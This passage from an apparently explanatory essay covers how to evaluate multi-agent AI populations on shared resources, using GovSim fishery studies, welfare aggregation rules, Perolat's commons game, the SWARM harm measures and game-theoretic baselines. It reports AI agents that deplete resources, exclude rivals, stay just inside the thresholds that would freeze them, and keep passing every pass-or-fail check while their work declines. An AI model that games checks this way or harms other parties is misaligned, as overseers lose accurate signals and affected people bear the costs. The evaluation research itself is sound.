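| Unequal | 12 | 120 | 100% | 0.6 | 20% | 0 | 100 |

Survival time separates only the greedy group from the rest. The early overfishers keep the lake at two fifths of its most productive level all year, but they register little over-use because GovSim calculates the limit from whatever stock is left. Once the lake is down to 40 tons, taking 20 a month counts as sustainable. The shortfall shows this depletion immediately. It is much less sensitive to the final-month sweepers because they do their damage in one month of twelve, and only the final stock shows that damage clearly.

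In the unequal group, the lake is in perfect condition, yet a fifth of the catches count as over-use. High over-use can therefore mean unfairness instead of depletion. *Kant-Q* (2026), which trained simple trial-and-error learners on GovSim's fishery, reported a similar case. In one result, the lake survived all 12 months and the agents landed 113 tons on average, but equality was only 0.70 and over-use reached 16 per cent. When the agents explored differently during training, every agent landed the full 120 tons without any over-use.

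This is also a reason to be careful with combined scores. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ran GovSim with four language models and, for compact comparison, combined the metrics into one score that gives most weight to survival time, survival rate and low over-use. The early overfishers would do well on all three. Survival rate is also calculated from survival time, so a collapse counts twice.

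### What the 2024 models did

Piatti and colleagues tested more than a dozen models, running each five times in each of three scenarios. The models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. No model preserved the resource in all 15 runs. GPT-4o came closest, preserving it in 8, and this survival rate of 53.3 per cent is the source of the often-repeated "below 54 per cent". Many smaller models, such as Llama-3-8B, used up the resource in the first month of every run.

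The averages conceal large differences between scenarios:

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20.0% |

GPT-4-turbo preserved the fishery in every run but never the pasture, although the same harvests have the same consequences in both. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents have to think only about fish, whereas the pasture involves both sheep and grass. A survival rate from one scenario is therefore weak evidence about how a model will treat another resource, even one that regrows in the same way.

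Conversation helped the agents limit their use of the resource. The researchers removed the discussion phase for the four models in the table and found that agents without it overused the resource by 22 per cent. They do not make clear whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one.

The other intervention drew on *universalization*, which means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. The researchers warned each agent, in one sentence added to its memory, that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. Average survival rose by 4 months and total gain by 29 units, excluding two combinations of model and scenario that already had the longest possible survival time.

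The sentence may have helped mainly by giving the agents the sustainable limit as a number, rather than by prompting moral reasoning. Many of the models were bad at working out that limit. When Piatti and colleagues asked them to choose a catch outside the group simulation, even the best chose a sustainable one at most 30 per cent of the time, and models that did better on this test also kept the resource from collapsing for longer. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by giving one set of groups only the number and another only the question.

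### The reproduction and newer models

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery scenario with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and the newer DeepSeek-V3 kept the fish stock from collapsing for all 12 months in every run. The two GPT models had also done so in every run of the original fishery, so the reproduction confirms that result. It does not show an improvement on the 53.3 per cent survival rate, because it did not test the scenarios in which those models had failed.

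In the reproduction, GPT-4o's agents landed 71 tons each out of a possible 120, with no over-use. If no agent ever exceeds its share of the limit, the stock cannot fall, so the lake must have stayed full while these groups fished too cautiously, taking about 30 of the 50 tons available each month. Measuring only the lake's condition would not distinguish them from GPT-4-turbo's agents, which landed all 120 tons each.

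Curvo and colleagues also tested a reversed version of the problem, in which agents who shared a house had to remove trash before it made the place unlivable. The researchers describe this scenario as mathematically equivalent to the fishery. Eight of the eleven models lasted 12 months in every run, compared with three of the eleven in the fishery. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns with the trash, which they never did with the fishing. This is more evidence that survival depends heavily on how the task describes the resource.

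Some other figures are hard to compare across the two papers. Llama-3-70B has over-use of 39 per cent in the original fishery and 100 per cent in the reproduction, although its groups ruined the lake within two months in both. The reproduction also reports an average gain of 30 tons per agent for Llama-2-7B, whose lake lasted one month. Five agents can't catch 30 tons each from a lake that holds 100, so either the calculation contains an error or gain measures something other than catch. Evaluators can check for this kind of problem in any run, because the total catch must equal the starting stock plus all regrowth minus the final stock.

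More recent models appear to do better, though the evidence is indirect. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, in a version of the fishery where each agent needs 7 tons a month to survive. An agent that falls short draws on its savings and drops out permanently when they run out. The five agents need 35 tons a month in total and a full lake yields 50, so it can support all of them.

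In the version where agents could talk but not pass laws, 29 of the 40 runs (72.5 per cent) lasted 12 rounds with at least one agent still active. The survival rate in the 2024 fishery was 20 per cent, averaged over all the models that Piatti and colleagues list. The two studies differ too much in their rules and range of models to credit the whole gap to progress. Several of Rehm's models are also the lightweight versions of their families, so the 72.5 per cent figure may understate what the strongest current models would do.

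Only 21 of those 40 runs, or 52.5 per cent, lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving. In another eight, the lake survived but at least one agent starved, and an evaluator who checked only the lake would have recorded a success. Starvation can even help the lake, because a starved agent no longer fishes. A healthy stock therefore does not prove that those who depend on it are well.

The score also depends on how the agents reason. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran GovSim without communication and compared two ways of structuring an agent's reasoning, with the same information provided in both. The total gain was 207 when each agent predicted what the others would do and responded to that, and 400 when each agent used its assigned role and the situation to work out how the group should divide the task. An evaluator who changes the agents' instructions therefore has to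 run the test again.

### Resources with no known growth rule

An evaluator can calculate S* for the lake because its growth rule is specified. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their own level depends on the logistic rule they assumed. Agents may also use up resources that have no known growth rule, such as the attention of the people who review their work or the public's trust in what it reads.

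If an evaluator can count the resource, a wrong guess at S* does limited harm. Suppose the evaluator sets the fishery's S* at 40 tons when it is actually 50. The greedy group then crosses it in month 2 instead of month 1. Its shortfall is 0.25 after two months instead of 0.4, and 0.875 after twelve instead of 0.9. The mistake delays the warning by a month but barely changes the result for a complete collapse. The evaluator can report the shortfall for several plausible values of S* to show whether a less extreme conclusion depends on the guess.

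Attention has no obvious unit, so an evaluator must use *proxies*, measurable quantities that should move with the one of interest. For example, suppose ten volunteers review proposed changes to a piece of free software, and together they can read 100 a week carefully. Coding agents then raise the number of submissions from 80 a week to 150. If the volunteers keep reading carefully, the queue grows by 50 a week, and its length is a good proxy. But they may start to skim, in which case the queue stays empty while more mistakes get through.

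To detect skimming, the evaluator could agree with the project's maintainers to mix in some harmless submissions with known faults and record how many of the faults the volunteers find. If they used to find nine in ten and now find six, their attention is stretched even though the queue is empty. Neither proxy would show that two volunteers are about to quit. A count of active reviewers would fall only after they had left, just as the catch records revealed the empty lake only in month 3. It is safer to track several proxies that are unlikely to fail in the same way.

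Such proxies can show whether the resource's condition is getting worse, and which of two agent populations puts more strain on the same reviewers. They can't show how close the reviewers are to giving up, or how heavy a load they could bear indefinitely, because that depends on how quickly attention recovers. An evaluator can learn something about recovery by stopping the agents' submissions for two weeks and seeing whether the reviewers find nine faults in ten again. If they don't, the damage may be closer to a lasting loss of capacity. But recovery from mild strain doesn't guarantee recovery from severe strain. In the fishery, 20 tons of fish can restock the lake in three months, but the stock can't recover once all the fish are gone.

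Trust is harder still to measure, because more of it is not always better. If an agent is often wrong, a fall in trust may be an improvement, and a survey that asks people how much they trust AI systems can't show whether it is. The evaluator can show people true and false statements from the agents and record how many of each they accept. Suppose that, after a month with unreliable agents, people accept 60 per cent of the true statements instead of 90, and 20 per cent of the false ones instead of 30. They have become slightly harder to fool, but they now reject many more true statements. The evaluator should repeat the test with statements by human writers, because readers who can't tell agents' writing from people's may begin to doubt both.

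## Combining the welfare of many parties into a result

The greedy group and the lopsided group each ended the year with an empty fishery and a total catch of 160 tons. Each agent in the greedy group got 32 tons, while in the lopsided group the large taker got 53.3 and each of the others got 26.7. The state of the fishery doesn't show which outcome is better. To compare them, an evaluator needs a measure of *welfare*, which combines how well off each affected party is according to a stated rule. Each rule involves a judgement about whose gains matter most.

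### Five rules for combining results

Let u₁ to uₙ be what each of n parties gets. The usual rules are:

total = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

average = total / n

minimum = the smallest of u₁ to uₙ

geometric mean = (u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ)^(1/n)

equality = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |uᵢ − uⱼ| / (2n × total)

The total counts each ton equally, whoever lands it, so taking 10 tons from the poorest agent to give 11 to the richest is an improvement. The average ranks outcomes the same way as long as the number of parties stays fixed. The minimum, a rule economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, depends only on the worst-off party, so a small gain for that party outweighs any losses to the others as long as none of them ends up worse off than that party. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) also describes leximin, a variant that breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off party, then the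 third, and so on.

Doubling one agent's catch raises the geometric mean, or *Nash welfare*, by the same factor no matter which agent it is, so an extra ton counts for more if it goes to an agent that has little. Many researchers use the plain product, which gives the same ranking when the number of agents is fixed. *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2026) points out that the score drops to zero if even one agent gets nothing.

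The fraction in the equality formula is the Gini coefficient, which compares every party with every other and expresses the differences relative to the total. In the lopsided group, eight of the ordered pairs include the large taker, and each has a gap of 26.7 tons. The gaps add up to 213.3 tons. Dividing by 2 × 5 × 160 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.133, so equality is 0.867.

| Population | Total | Average | Minimum | Geometric mean | Equality |
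|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained (120 each) | 600 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 1 |
| Unequal (360 for one, 60 for each of the others) | 600 | 120 | 60 | 85.9 | 0.6 |
| Greedy (32 each) | 160 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 1 |
| Lopsided (53.3 for one, 26.7 for each of the others) | 160 | 32 | 26.7 | 30.6 | 0.867 |

The greedy group ties with the lopsided group on the total and average and beats it on everything else. It is also perfectly equal, like the restrained group, although it has destroyed the resource it depended on. None of the five rules includes the fish stock. If the evaluator adds next year's fishers as a sixth party, they get nothing from either of the last two groups, so the minimum and the geometric mean fall to zero for those groups.

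Equality is a poor way to choose between populations. Every agent in the unequal group catches more than every agent in the greedy group, yet the greedy group scores higher on equality. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, show the same fault with two outcomes, where the one with the better Gini coefficient has higher costs for both parties. They also give a rule that combines the average with the Gini coefficient. The simplest version for catches, rather than costs, multiplies the average by equality. It gives 120 for the restrained group, 72 for the unequal one, 32 for the greedy one and 27.7 for the lopsided one.

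An evaluator who can't decide how much weight the worst-off deserve can try several weights. *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses a single formula, the power mean, that covers most of these rules:

power mean = ((1/n) × Σ uᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

The power mean equals the average at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as p falls without limit. The lopsided group scores 32 at p = 1, 30.6 at p = 0 and 29.6 at p = −1, while the greedy group scores 32 throughout. The greedy outcome is therefore at least as good whenever the worst-off get equal or extra weight (p ≤ 1), and the evaluator can report that without choosing a value of p.

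### Comparing one party's gains with another's

The agents' catches in the fishery are easy to add because they are all in tons. If the evaluator also counts the village, whose welfare is measured in days with a clean beach, the result can depend on the unit used for the catch. Suppose that under plan A, the agents land 600 tons a year and the village has 100 clean days. Under plan B, the agents spend time bringing their waste ashore, so they land 560 tons and the village has 150 clean days. Adding tons to days gives 700 for A and 710 for B, so B wins. If the evaluator records the catch in kilograms instead, the sums are 600,100 and 560,150, and A wins.

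Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, warn that engineers often add up costs without noticing that they have assumed a common unit. Drawing on older results from economics, they and Hall and colleagues match the rule to what the evaluator can honestly compare:

| What the evaluator can compare across parties | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Who is worse off, but not by how much | Minimum |
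| Nothing, although each party's own gains are measurable | Product of the gains over a benchmark |
| Gains and losses, but not how well off each party is overall | Total, with weights if some parties have a stronger claim |
| Both | Average, adjusted for inequality |

Multiplying the parties' welfare avoids the problem of units. Plan A scores 600 × 100 = 60,000 and plan B scores 560 × 150 = 84,000, so B is 1.4 times as good, and this ratio is the same in kilograms. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) describes a two-player game in which the best possible total is 3/2 of the total the players reach when each acts in its own interest. Tripling the numbers that record one player's payoff changes this ratio to 13/8, although it gives neither player a reason to act differently. The same ratio calculated with products stays at 9/4.

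But the product also needs a benchmark outcome from which to measure each party's gain. The figures above use zero. If the benchmark is instead last year's outcome, when the agents landed 550 tons and the beach had no clean days, plan A scores 50 × 100 = 5,000 and plan B scores 10 × 150 = 1,500, so A wins. The evaluator therefore has to defend the choice of benchmark, though no longer the choice of unit. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues discuss irrigation, where farmers' crops differ too much for anyone to compare the value of their water. If the benchmark is no water, the product leads to the familiar rule of giving each farmer water in proportion to their water rights.

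The level of comparison also limits what an evaluator can claim about a score. If the parties' welfare scales share a unit but not a meaningful zero, "welfare rose by 20 per cent" is not a meaningful claim. The evaluator can still compare two changes, for example by saying that moving to plan B gains three times as much as moving to plan C. Welfare efficiency, which rescales a total between a stated floor and the best attainable result, is a comparison of this kind. Hall and colleagues recommend publishing the assumed level of comparison with the rule and its weights.

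### When the number of parties changes

Totals and averages rank outcomes the same way when the number of parties is fixed, but they can rank them differently when it changes. Suppose five cautious agents in a fishery each catch 8 tons a month, or 96 a year, leaving 10 tons a month that could be caught without depleting the stock. Five newcomers then each catch 2 tons a month, or 24 a year, and the original agents lose nothing. The yearly total rises from 480 to 600 tons, but the average per agent falls from 96 to 60, so an evaluator who goes by the average would turn the newcomers away.

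Ranking by the total also has the awkward consequence of putting 600 agents with 1 ton each above five agents with 119 tons each, because 600 is more than 595. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains the general problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed in 1984. If only the total matters, a large enough increase in numbers can make up for any loss in the quality of people's lives. Greaves reports in *Population axiology* that all the existing theories face serious objections, and that theorems show no theory can satisfy certain sets of attractive conditions together.

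Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by fixing the list of parties in advance. In Rehm's version of the fishery, agents that starve drop out. Suppose four agents land 120 tons each and a fifth lands 10 before it drops out. The average is 98 tons, but it rises to 120 if the evaluator includes only the agents still active at the end, so the fifth agent's failure improves the score.

Because software is easy to copy, an owner can change equality per agent without changing how much each owner catches. Suppose the owner of the large taker replaces it with two agents that take 10 tons a month each. The fishery now has six agents that land 26.7 tons each, and equality per agent rises from 0.867 to 1, but one owner still lands twice as much as each of the others. The evaluator should therefore calculate welfare over principals and other affected people, regardless of how many agents they use.

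### Four measures in the commons game

Perolat and colleagues modelled how agents that learn independently use a shared resource. They introduced several measures of the outcome because, they argue, no single number can adequately track the state of such a system. In their commons game, agents move around a grid and collect apples. At each step, a collected apple has a 1 per cent chance of regrowing if one or two others remain within two squares of it, 5 per cent if three or four remain, and 10 per cent if more than four remain. If none remain, it never regrows in that episode. An agent can also fire a beam that removes another agent from play for 25 steps. The beam does not directly change either agent's reward, but the target misses its chance to collect apples and the shooter loses time aiming.

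Each agent learned separately, through a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network in place of the table, and its only reward was its own apples. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. To follow what happened in groups, the researchers calculated four measures for each episode of 1,000 steps:

efficiency: U = E[Σ Rᵢ / T]

equality: E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N × Σ Rᵢ)

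sustainability: S = E[(1/N) × Σ tᵢ]

peace: P = E[N × T − time-out steps] / T

N is the number of agents, T the number of steps and Rᵢ the number of apples agent i collects. E before a square bracket means an average over episodes. Efficiency is therefore the number of apples the whole group collects per step, although the paper describes it as an average over players. Peace is the average number of agents in play. In the sustainability formula, tᵢ is the average time at which agent i collects its apples, so a low value means the group collected most of its apples early.

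Sustainability in this sense measures when the agents harvest, not how much stock remains. If each ton in the fishery counts once, as each apple does, the average catch time is month 1.9 for the greedy agents and month 6.5 for the restrained agents. The agents that catch all the remaining fish in month 12 score highest, at 6.9, because their final haul comes so late.

Training went through three phases. In the first, which the researchers call naivety and which lasted about 900 episodes, agents started by moving at random and gradually learned to find apples. Apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was near its peak. Peace rose because the agents found no benefit in the beam and stopped using it.

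In the next phase, tragedy, the agents had become so good at harvesting that they stripped the map of apples about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500, in the phase called maturity, efficiency and sustainability recovered and ended slightly above their starting levels. Peace declined at the same time because the agents had learned to remove one another from play, first when apples were scarce and later even when they were plentiful. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples had time to regrow. In a comparison without the beam, the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended.

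Late in training, each agent did better by using the beam whatever the others did, but the average return was highest when seven of the agents never used it. In another version, only one of the twelve agents had a beam. That agent guarded a territory, harvested there sustainably and collected more than the others, which depleted most of the rest of the map. On maps with walled areas that had a single entrance, inequality rose because the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time.

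Comparing the start and end of training by efficiency alone would be misleading. The figures are almost the same, but the agents roam freely at the start and keep up the harvest at the end by shutting one another out. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a single number is not enough to describe what a group is doing.

It is weaker evidence that a single number can't rank outcomes. In this game, an agent in time-out loses only the apples it would have collected, and efficiency already accounts for that loss. If nothing else about a time-out matters, maturity is slightly better than naivety. But if the beam stands for driving people off their fishing grounds, exclusion matters in itself. The evaluator has to decide how much it matters, and can then include it in a score.

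### Expected harm and its trade-off with welfare

Evaluators often can't tell whether an interaction did harm, only how likely it is. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a simulator, SWARM, that gives every interaction between two agents a probability p of being beneficial instead of a label of safe or unsafe. "Distributional" here means that safety is a property of the whole set of interactions. The simulator combines signs such as task progress, repeated work and rejections by checkers into a score v between −1 and 1, and converts it with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v)). It then calculates:

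expected surplus = p × s⁺ − (1 − p) × s⁻

expected harm = (1 − p) × h

The two agents share the surplus, which is s⁺ if the interaction is beneficial and a loss of s⁻ if it isn't. An interaction that isn't beneficial also causes harm h, which falls on others unless a rule makes the agents bear it. In the baseline scenario, s⁺ is 2, s⁻ is 1 and h is 2. An interaction with a probability p = 0.6 of being beneficial gives the agents an expected gain of 0.8 and others an expected loss of 0.8. A test that passes every interaction with p above 0.5 would record a thousand of these as harmless.

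Four measures summarise the population:

- *Toxicity* is the average of 1 − p over accepted interactions.
- The *quality gap* is the average p of accepted interactions minus that of rejected ones. A negative gap means that the worse interactions are getting through.
- *Conditional loss* is the proposing agents' average payoff from accepted interactions minus their average payoff from all interactions.
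- *Spread* is (s⁺ + s⁻) multiplied by the difference in average p between accepted interactions and all interactions. It shows how much surplus the selection adds to a typical accepted interaction.

In a companion test, an agent cut its costs by 98 per cent while its work got worse. It still passed every pass-or-fail check, but the probability-based measures detected the decline. The absolute values of these measures are less trustworthy, because Aiersilan and Savitt have not calibrated p against human judgements. Since v cannot exceed 1, p cannot exceed 0.88, so even a population of flawless interactions would have a toxicity of 0.12.

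Some results show a trade-off between harm and welfare. One rule freezes any agent whose recent toxicity passes a limit. With the limit at 0.35, average toxicity was 0.300 and welfare was 108.5. Loosening it to 0.65 raised toxicity to 0.327 and welfare to 147.0. Tightening it to 0.20 made both worse, with toxicity at 0.335 and welfare at 38.2. Raising a tax on interactions from 0 to 30 per cent also made both worse, reducing welfare from 136.2 to 72.4 and increasing toxicity slightly.

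The main comparison is harder to interpret because the scenarios differed in more than their rules. Toxicity was 0.300 under both strict rules and no rules, but welfare was 40.2 per cent lower under strict rules, a loss Aiersilan and Savitt attribute to governance. The strict scenario also had one more opportunistic agent, an adversarial agent and different payoffs, so the rules may have kept toxicity from rising in a more dangerous population.

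Their most dramatic figure is probably due largely to how they counted harm. They varied the share of the expected harm that the agents themselves had to bear. As this share rose from 0 to 1, welfare fell linearly from 262.1 to −67.5, while toxicity stayed at 0.315. "Welfare" appears to mean the sum of the agents' payoffs, which leaves out the harm to others entirely when the share is 0. At a share of 1, the published formulas subtract the full harm from each of the two agents, so the sum includes it twice. At 0.5 the sum includes it once, and welfare is 97.3. Since the agents followed fixed scripts and behaved the same way at every setting, 97.3 is arguably the best estimate of welfare at all of them. In a companion simulation where the rule for accepting interactions could adapt, setting the share to 1 reduced toxicity by 34 per cent and raised welfare by 137 per cent.

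### One score or several measures

Combining the parties' welfare into one score lets a developer rank 40 versions of an agent and set a pass mark for release. An optimiser also needs a single quantity to maximise, not a list of separate measures. For example, *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) computes the best agreement for a whole group in two ways, by maximising the total of the payoffs and by maximising their product.

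Hall and colleagues give a more formal argument. Suppose someone can rank every pair of outcomes consistently and always prefers an outcome that is better for everyone. Suppose also that their ranking of two outcomes depends only on how the parties fare in those two, and that tiny changes never overturn a strict preference. By a theorem, a single function of the parties' results then reproduces the whole ranking. Anyone who accepts these conditions already has a single score in effect, and writing it down lets others inspect the weights. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) goes further and argues that Nash welfare already expresses both fairness and efficiency.

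Defenders of several measures can reject some of those conditions. They may doubt that every pair of outcomes is comparable, or hold that no extra catch makes up for an empty fishery. They can still reach decisions by setting minimums. An evaluator could require at least 50 tons of fish left at the end of the year and a catch of at least 84 tons for each agent (the 7 tons a month that Rehm's agents need), then choose the population with the highest total catch among those that meet both requirements. The agents that empty the fishery in month 12 have the highest total, 650 tons, but fail the stock minimum. The unequal group fails because four of its agents catch only 60 tons. The restrained group meets both minimums, so the evaluator would choose it.

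Aiersilan and Savitt used criteria of this kind, including a minimum level of activity and a limit on toxicity. Their highest total welfare, 354.8, came from a scenario with "threshold dancers", agents that stay just inside the limit at which the rules would freeze them. None of its five runs met all the criteria, because toxicity was too high. Total welfare was 96 per cent higher than in the baseline, but the scenario had eight agents and the baseline had five, so average welfare per agent was only 22 per cent higher.

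Minimums can encourage agents and their developers to aim just above them. They also make the verdict depend on small differences. If the minimum is 50 tons of fish, a population that leaves 49.9 fails, so noisy measurements can change the verdict from one run to the next. Reporting how far each result lies from each minimum helps with both problems.

When choosing which population to deploy, it is usually better to set minimums first and then compare the populations that meet them by a single score, because this prevents a large gain for some parties from hiding a collapse elsewhere. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) repeats an old point from welfare economics that any specific formula for welfare requires value judgements, and so does setting a minimum. If the evaluator lowers the required catch from 84 tons to 60, the unequal group also passes and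 ties with the restrained group at 600.

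## Choosing the baselines that make a result interpretable

The greedy group landed 160 tons in a year. To judge that figure, an evaluator has to compare it with a *baseline*, a reference outcome that could have happened in the same fishery. For example, five restrained agents land 600 tons, and five agents that grab everything at once land 100. Evaluators can use different baselines to answer different questions.

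| Baseline | Question it answers | How to compute it | When that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | Was a better result possible? | Prove a limit, try every combination, or search for one planner's best policy | Too many combinations, or an unknown growth rule |
| Non-cooperative equilibrium | Is this worse than self-interest predicts? | Find an outcome where no agent gains by changing only its own behaviour | Several equilibria, or none that a search can find |
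| World without the agents | Did the agents cause harm? | Run the environment with whatever people would do instead | Nobody knows what they would do |
| Human groups | Would people in the same position do better? | Give people the same rules, information and stakes | The rounds are too many or too fast for people |
| Random play | Did the agents' choices matter? | Draw every action by chance | The result depends on the range of actions allowed |

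A claim that the agents could have done better requires comparison with the first baseline, the social optimum, while a claim that they made things worse requires comparison with the third, what people achieved before the agents arrived. A population of agents can fall far short of the optimum and still improve on that earlier outcome.

### The social optimum

The *social optimum* is the highest total welfare that a single planner could reach with the same resource and actions. In the fishery, the year's catch equals the 100 tons at the start, plus all regrowth, minus what remains after the last catch. The fish regrow 11 times before the last catch, by at most 50 tons each time, so the total catch cannot exceed 100 + 11 × 50 = 650 tons. The planner reaches this limit by taking 50 tons a month for 11 months and all 100 in month 12.

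That plan leaves no fish because the total counts only this year's catch. If the evaluator requires a full stock at the start of month 13, the planner must leave 50 tons after the last catch, and the optimum falls to 600, which the restrained group achieves. Because the optimum depends on the condition set for the final stock, a report should state both.

Most environments don't allow such a short proof. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, study agents that each choose one of several identical network links for their traffic. Even there, finding the best arrangement is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. They instead use limits on how good the optimum can be, since the busiest link must carry at least the largest agent's traffic and at least the average load per link. An evaluator can similarly divide a population's welfare by an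 upper limit on welfare, which makes the population look somewhat worse than it is. Estimating the optimum by searching only simple policies has the opposite effect, because the agents may find something better than the search did.

### What self-interest predicts

In a *non-cooperative equilibrium*, no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. A little calculus is enough to find it in the commons game from *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026). Each of four players takes x tokens, between 0 and 30, and each token is worth 2.3 − 0.025X, where X is the group's total. A player's payoff is x(2.3 − 0.025X), and it stops rising when

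2.3 − 0.025X − 0.025x = 0

With four identical players, X is 4x, so each takes 18.4 tokens at the equilibrium. A planner maximising the group's total earnings, X(2.3 − 0.025X), would take 11.5 per player. The group earns 33.9 at the equilibrium and 52.9 at the optimum. The resource still returns 0.46 per token at the equilibrium, so self-interest predicts overuse here but not collapse.

An equilibrium baseline can predict collapse in the fishery. Suppose each of the five agents may request up to 100 tons a month, and all of them request the maximum. Each gets 20 tons, which exhausts the fish. An agent that requests only 50 tons gets 11.1, and the other four take the rest, so nobody gains by holding back. Immediate exhaustion, with a total catch of 100 tons, is therefore an equilibrium. No equilibrium can be worse for any agent, because an agent that requests 100 tons in month 1 gets at least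 20 whatever the others do.

Whether a better equilibrium exists depends on what plans the agents can make. If each must choose one whole number of tons and request it every month, five agents requesting 10 tons each are also in equilibrium. An agent that switches to 11 ends the year with 63.2 tons instead of 120, and one that switches to 100 ends with 71.4. But if the agents can change their requests each month and know when the year ends, restraint breaks down. In month 12 no agent has a reason to leave any fish, so everyone requests 100 tons and gets 20. In month 11, an agent that keeps to 10 can therefore expect 30 tons over the two months, while one that requests 100 gets 71.4 at once. The same reasoning rules out restraint in month 10 and every earlier month.

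An evaluator who reports "the equilibrium" therefore has to state which plans the calculation allowed and whether it found more than one equilibrium. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) does this for a game in which six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. Everyone paying nothing is an equilibrium at every p below 1, and each player paying 20 over the ten rounds is also an equilibrium when p is at least 0.5. At p = 0.9, players end with an average of 4 units each in the first equilibrium and 20 in the second, so the same result could be far above one and below the other.

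The best average payoff per player in this game is the larger of 40(1 − p) and 20. At p = 0.1 it is 36, so a group whose members contribute 20 each reaches the target, and scores a perfect success rate, but gives up 44 per cent of the best payoff. Four of the five models that Huynh and colleagues tested contributed about that much at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, which is a mistake whatever the other players do, because contributing then can only lower a player's own payoff.

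### The price of anarchy

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed comparing the worst equilibrium with the optimum to measure what a system loses when nobody coordinates it. In their simplest case, two agents each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links. At the optimum they take different links, so the busier link carries 1 unit. In the worst equilibrium, each agent picks a link by tossing a coin, and neither can gain by changing its odds. Half the time they pick the same link, which then carries 2 units, so the average load on the busier link is 1.5, or 3/2 of the optimum. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou prove that this ratio never exceeds 3/2 with two identical links, however many agents there are.

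For payoffs, the *price of anarchy* is

price of anarchy = social optimum / welfare at the worst equilibrium

In the fishery with free monthly choices, the price of anarchy is 650/100 = 6.5. With fixed whole-ton plans the optimum is 600, so the price of anarchy is 6. The related *price of stability* uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. It is 1 under the fixed plans, where restraint is an equilibrium, and 6.5 under free choice, where the agents catch all the fish immediately in every equilibrium.

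| Game | Optimum | Worst equilibrium | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery, free monthly choice | 650 | 100 | 6.5 |
| Collective risk at p = 0.9, per player | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Ten-player commons | 300 | 100 | 3 |
| Four-player commons | 52.9 | 33.9 | 1.56 |
| Bidding for shares of a fixed capacity | varies | at least 3/4 of the optimum | at most 1.33 |

The ten-player commons comes from *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026). Each player can take up to 10 units from a pool of 100, and whatever remains is tripled and shared equally. Taking a unit gives the player 1 and reduces its share of the pool by 0.3, so everyone takes 10, although the group would earn three times as much by taking nothing. In the fishery, taking nothing is the worst possible plan. The last row comes from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in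 Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026). Selfish bidding there can send capacity to the wrong agents but can't destroy any, which is probably why the loss is so much smaller.

Some writers invert the ratio. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) divides the worst equilibrium by the optimum, so a higher figure is better, and the fishery would score 0.154. *Cities at Play* (2026) puts the optimum in the numerator, as here, and describes an invented neighbourhood in which the ratio grows without limit. A reader has to check the definition before comparing two published figures.

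A low price of anarchy is reassuring only if the agents reach an equilibrium. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) lists reasons they might not. If there are several equilibria, the agents may fail to settle on the same one. Finding an equilibrium may also take too much computation, or there may be no equilibrium in which each agent sticks to a single choice.

His remedy is a type of proof that barely uses the equilibrium. Let C(s) be the total cost of outcome s, and s* the optimum. Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) is agent i's cost if it alone switches to its part in the optimum. Suppose that for every s

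Σ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s), with μ < 1

At an equilibrium no agent gains by switching, so C(s) is no larger than the left side. Rearranging gives C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s*). In traffic networks where delay grows linearly with load, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 satisfy the inequality, so selfish routing causes at most 2.5 times the optimal total delay. The inequality holds for every outcome, so the limit also covers agents that keep learning and never settle, as long as each does as well over time as its best single fixed choice would have done. But the guarantee requires agents to play the same game repeatedly, so it doesn't apply to a fishery, where each month's catch changes the next month's game.

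### Welfare efficiency and its floor

*Welfare efficiency* places a result between a stated floor and the social optimum:

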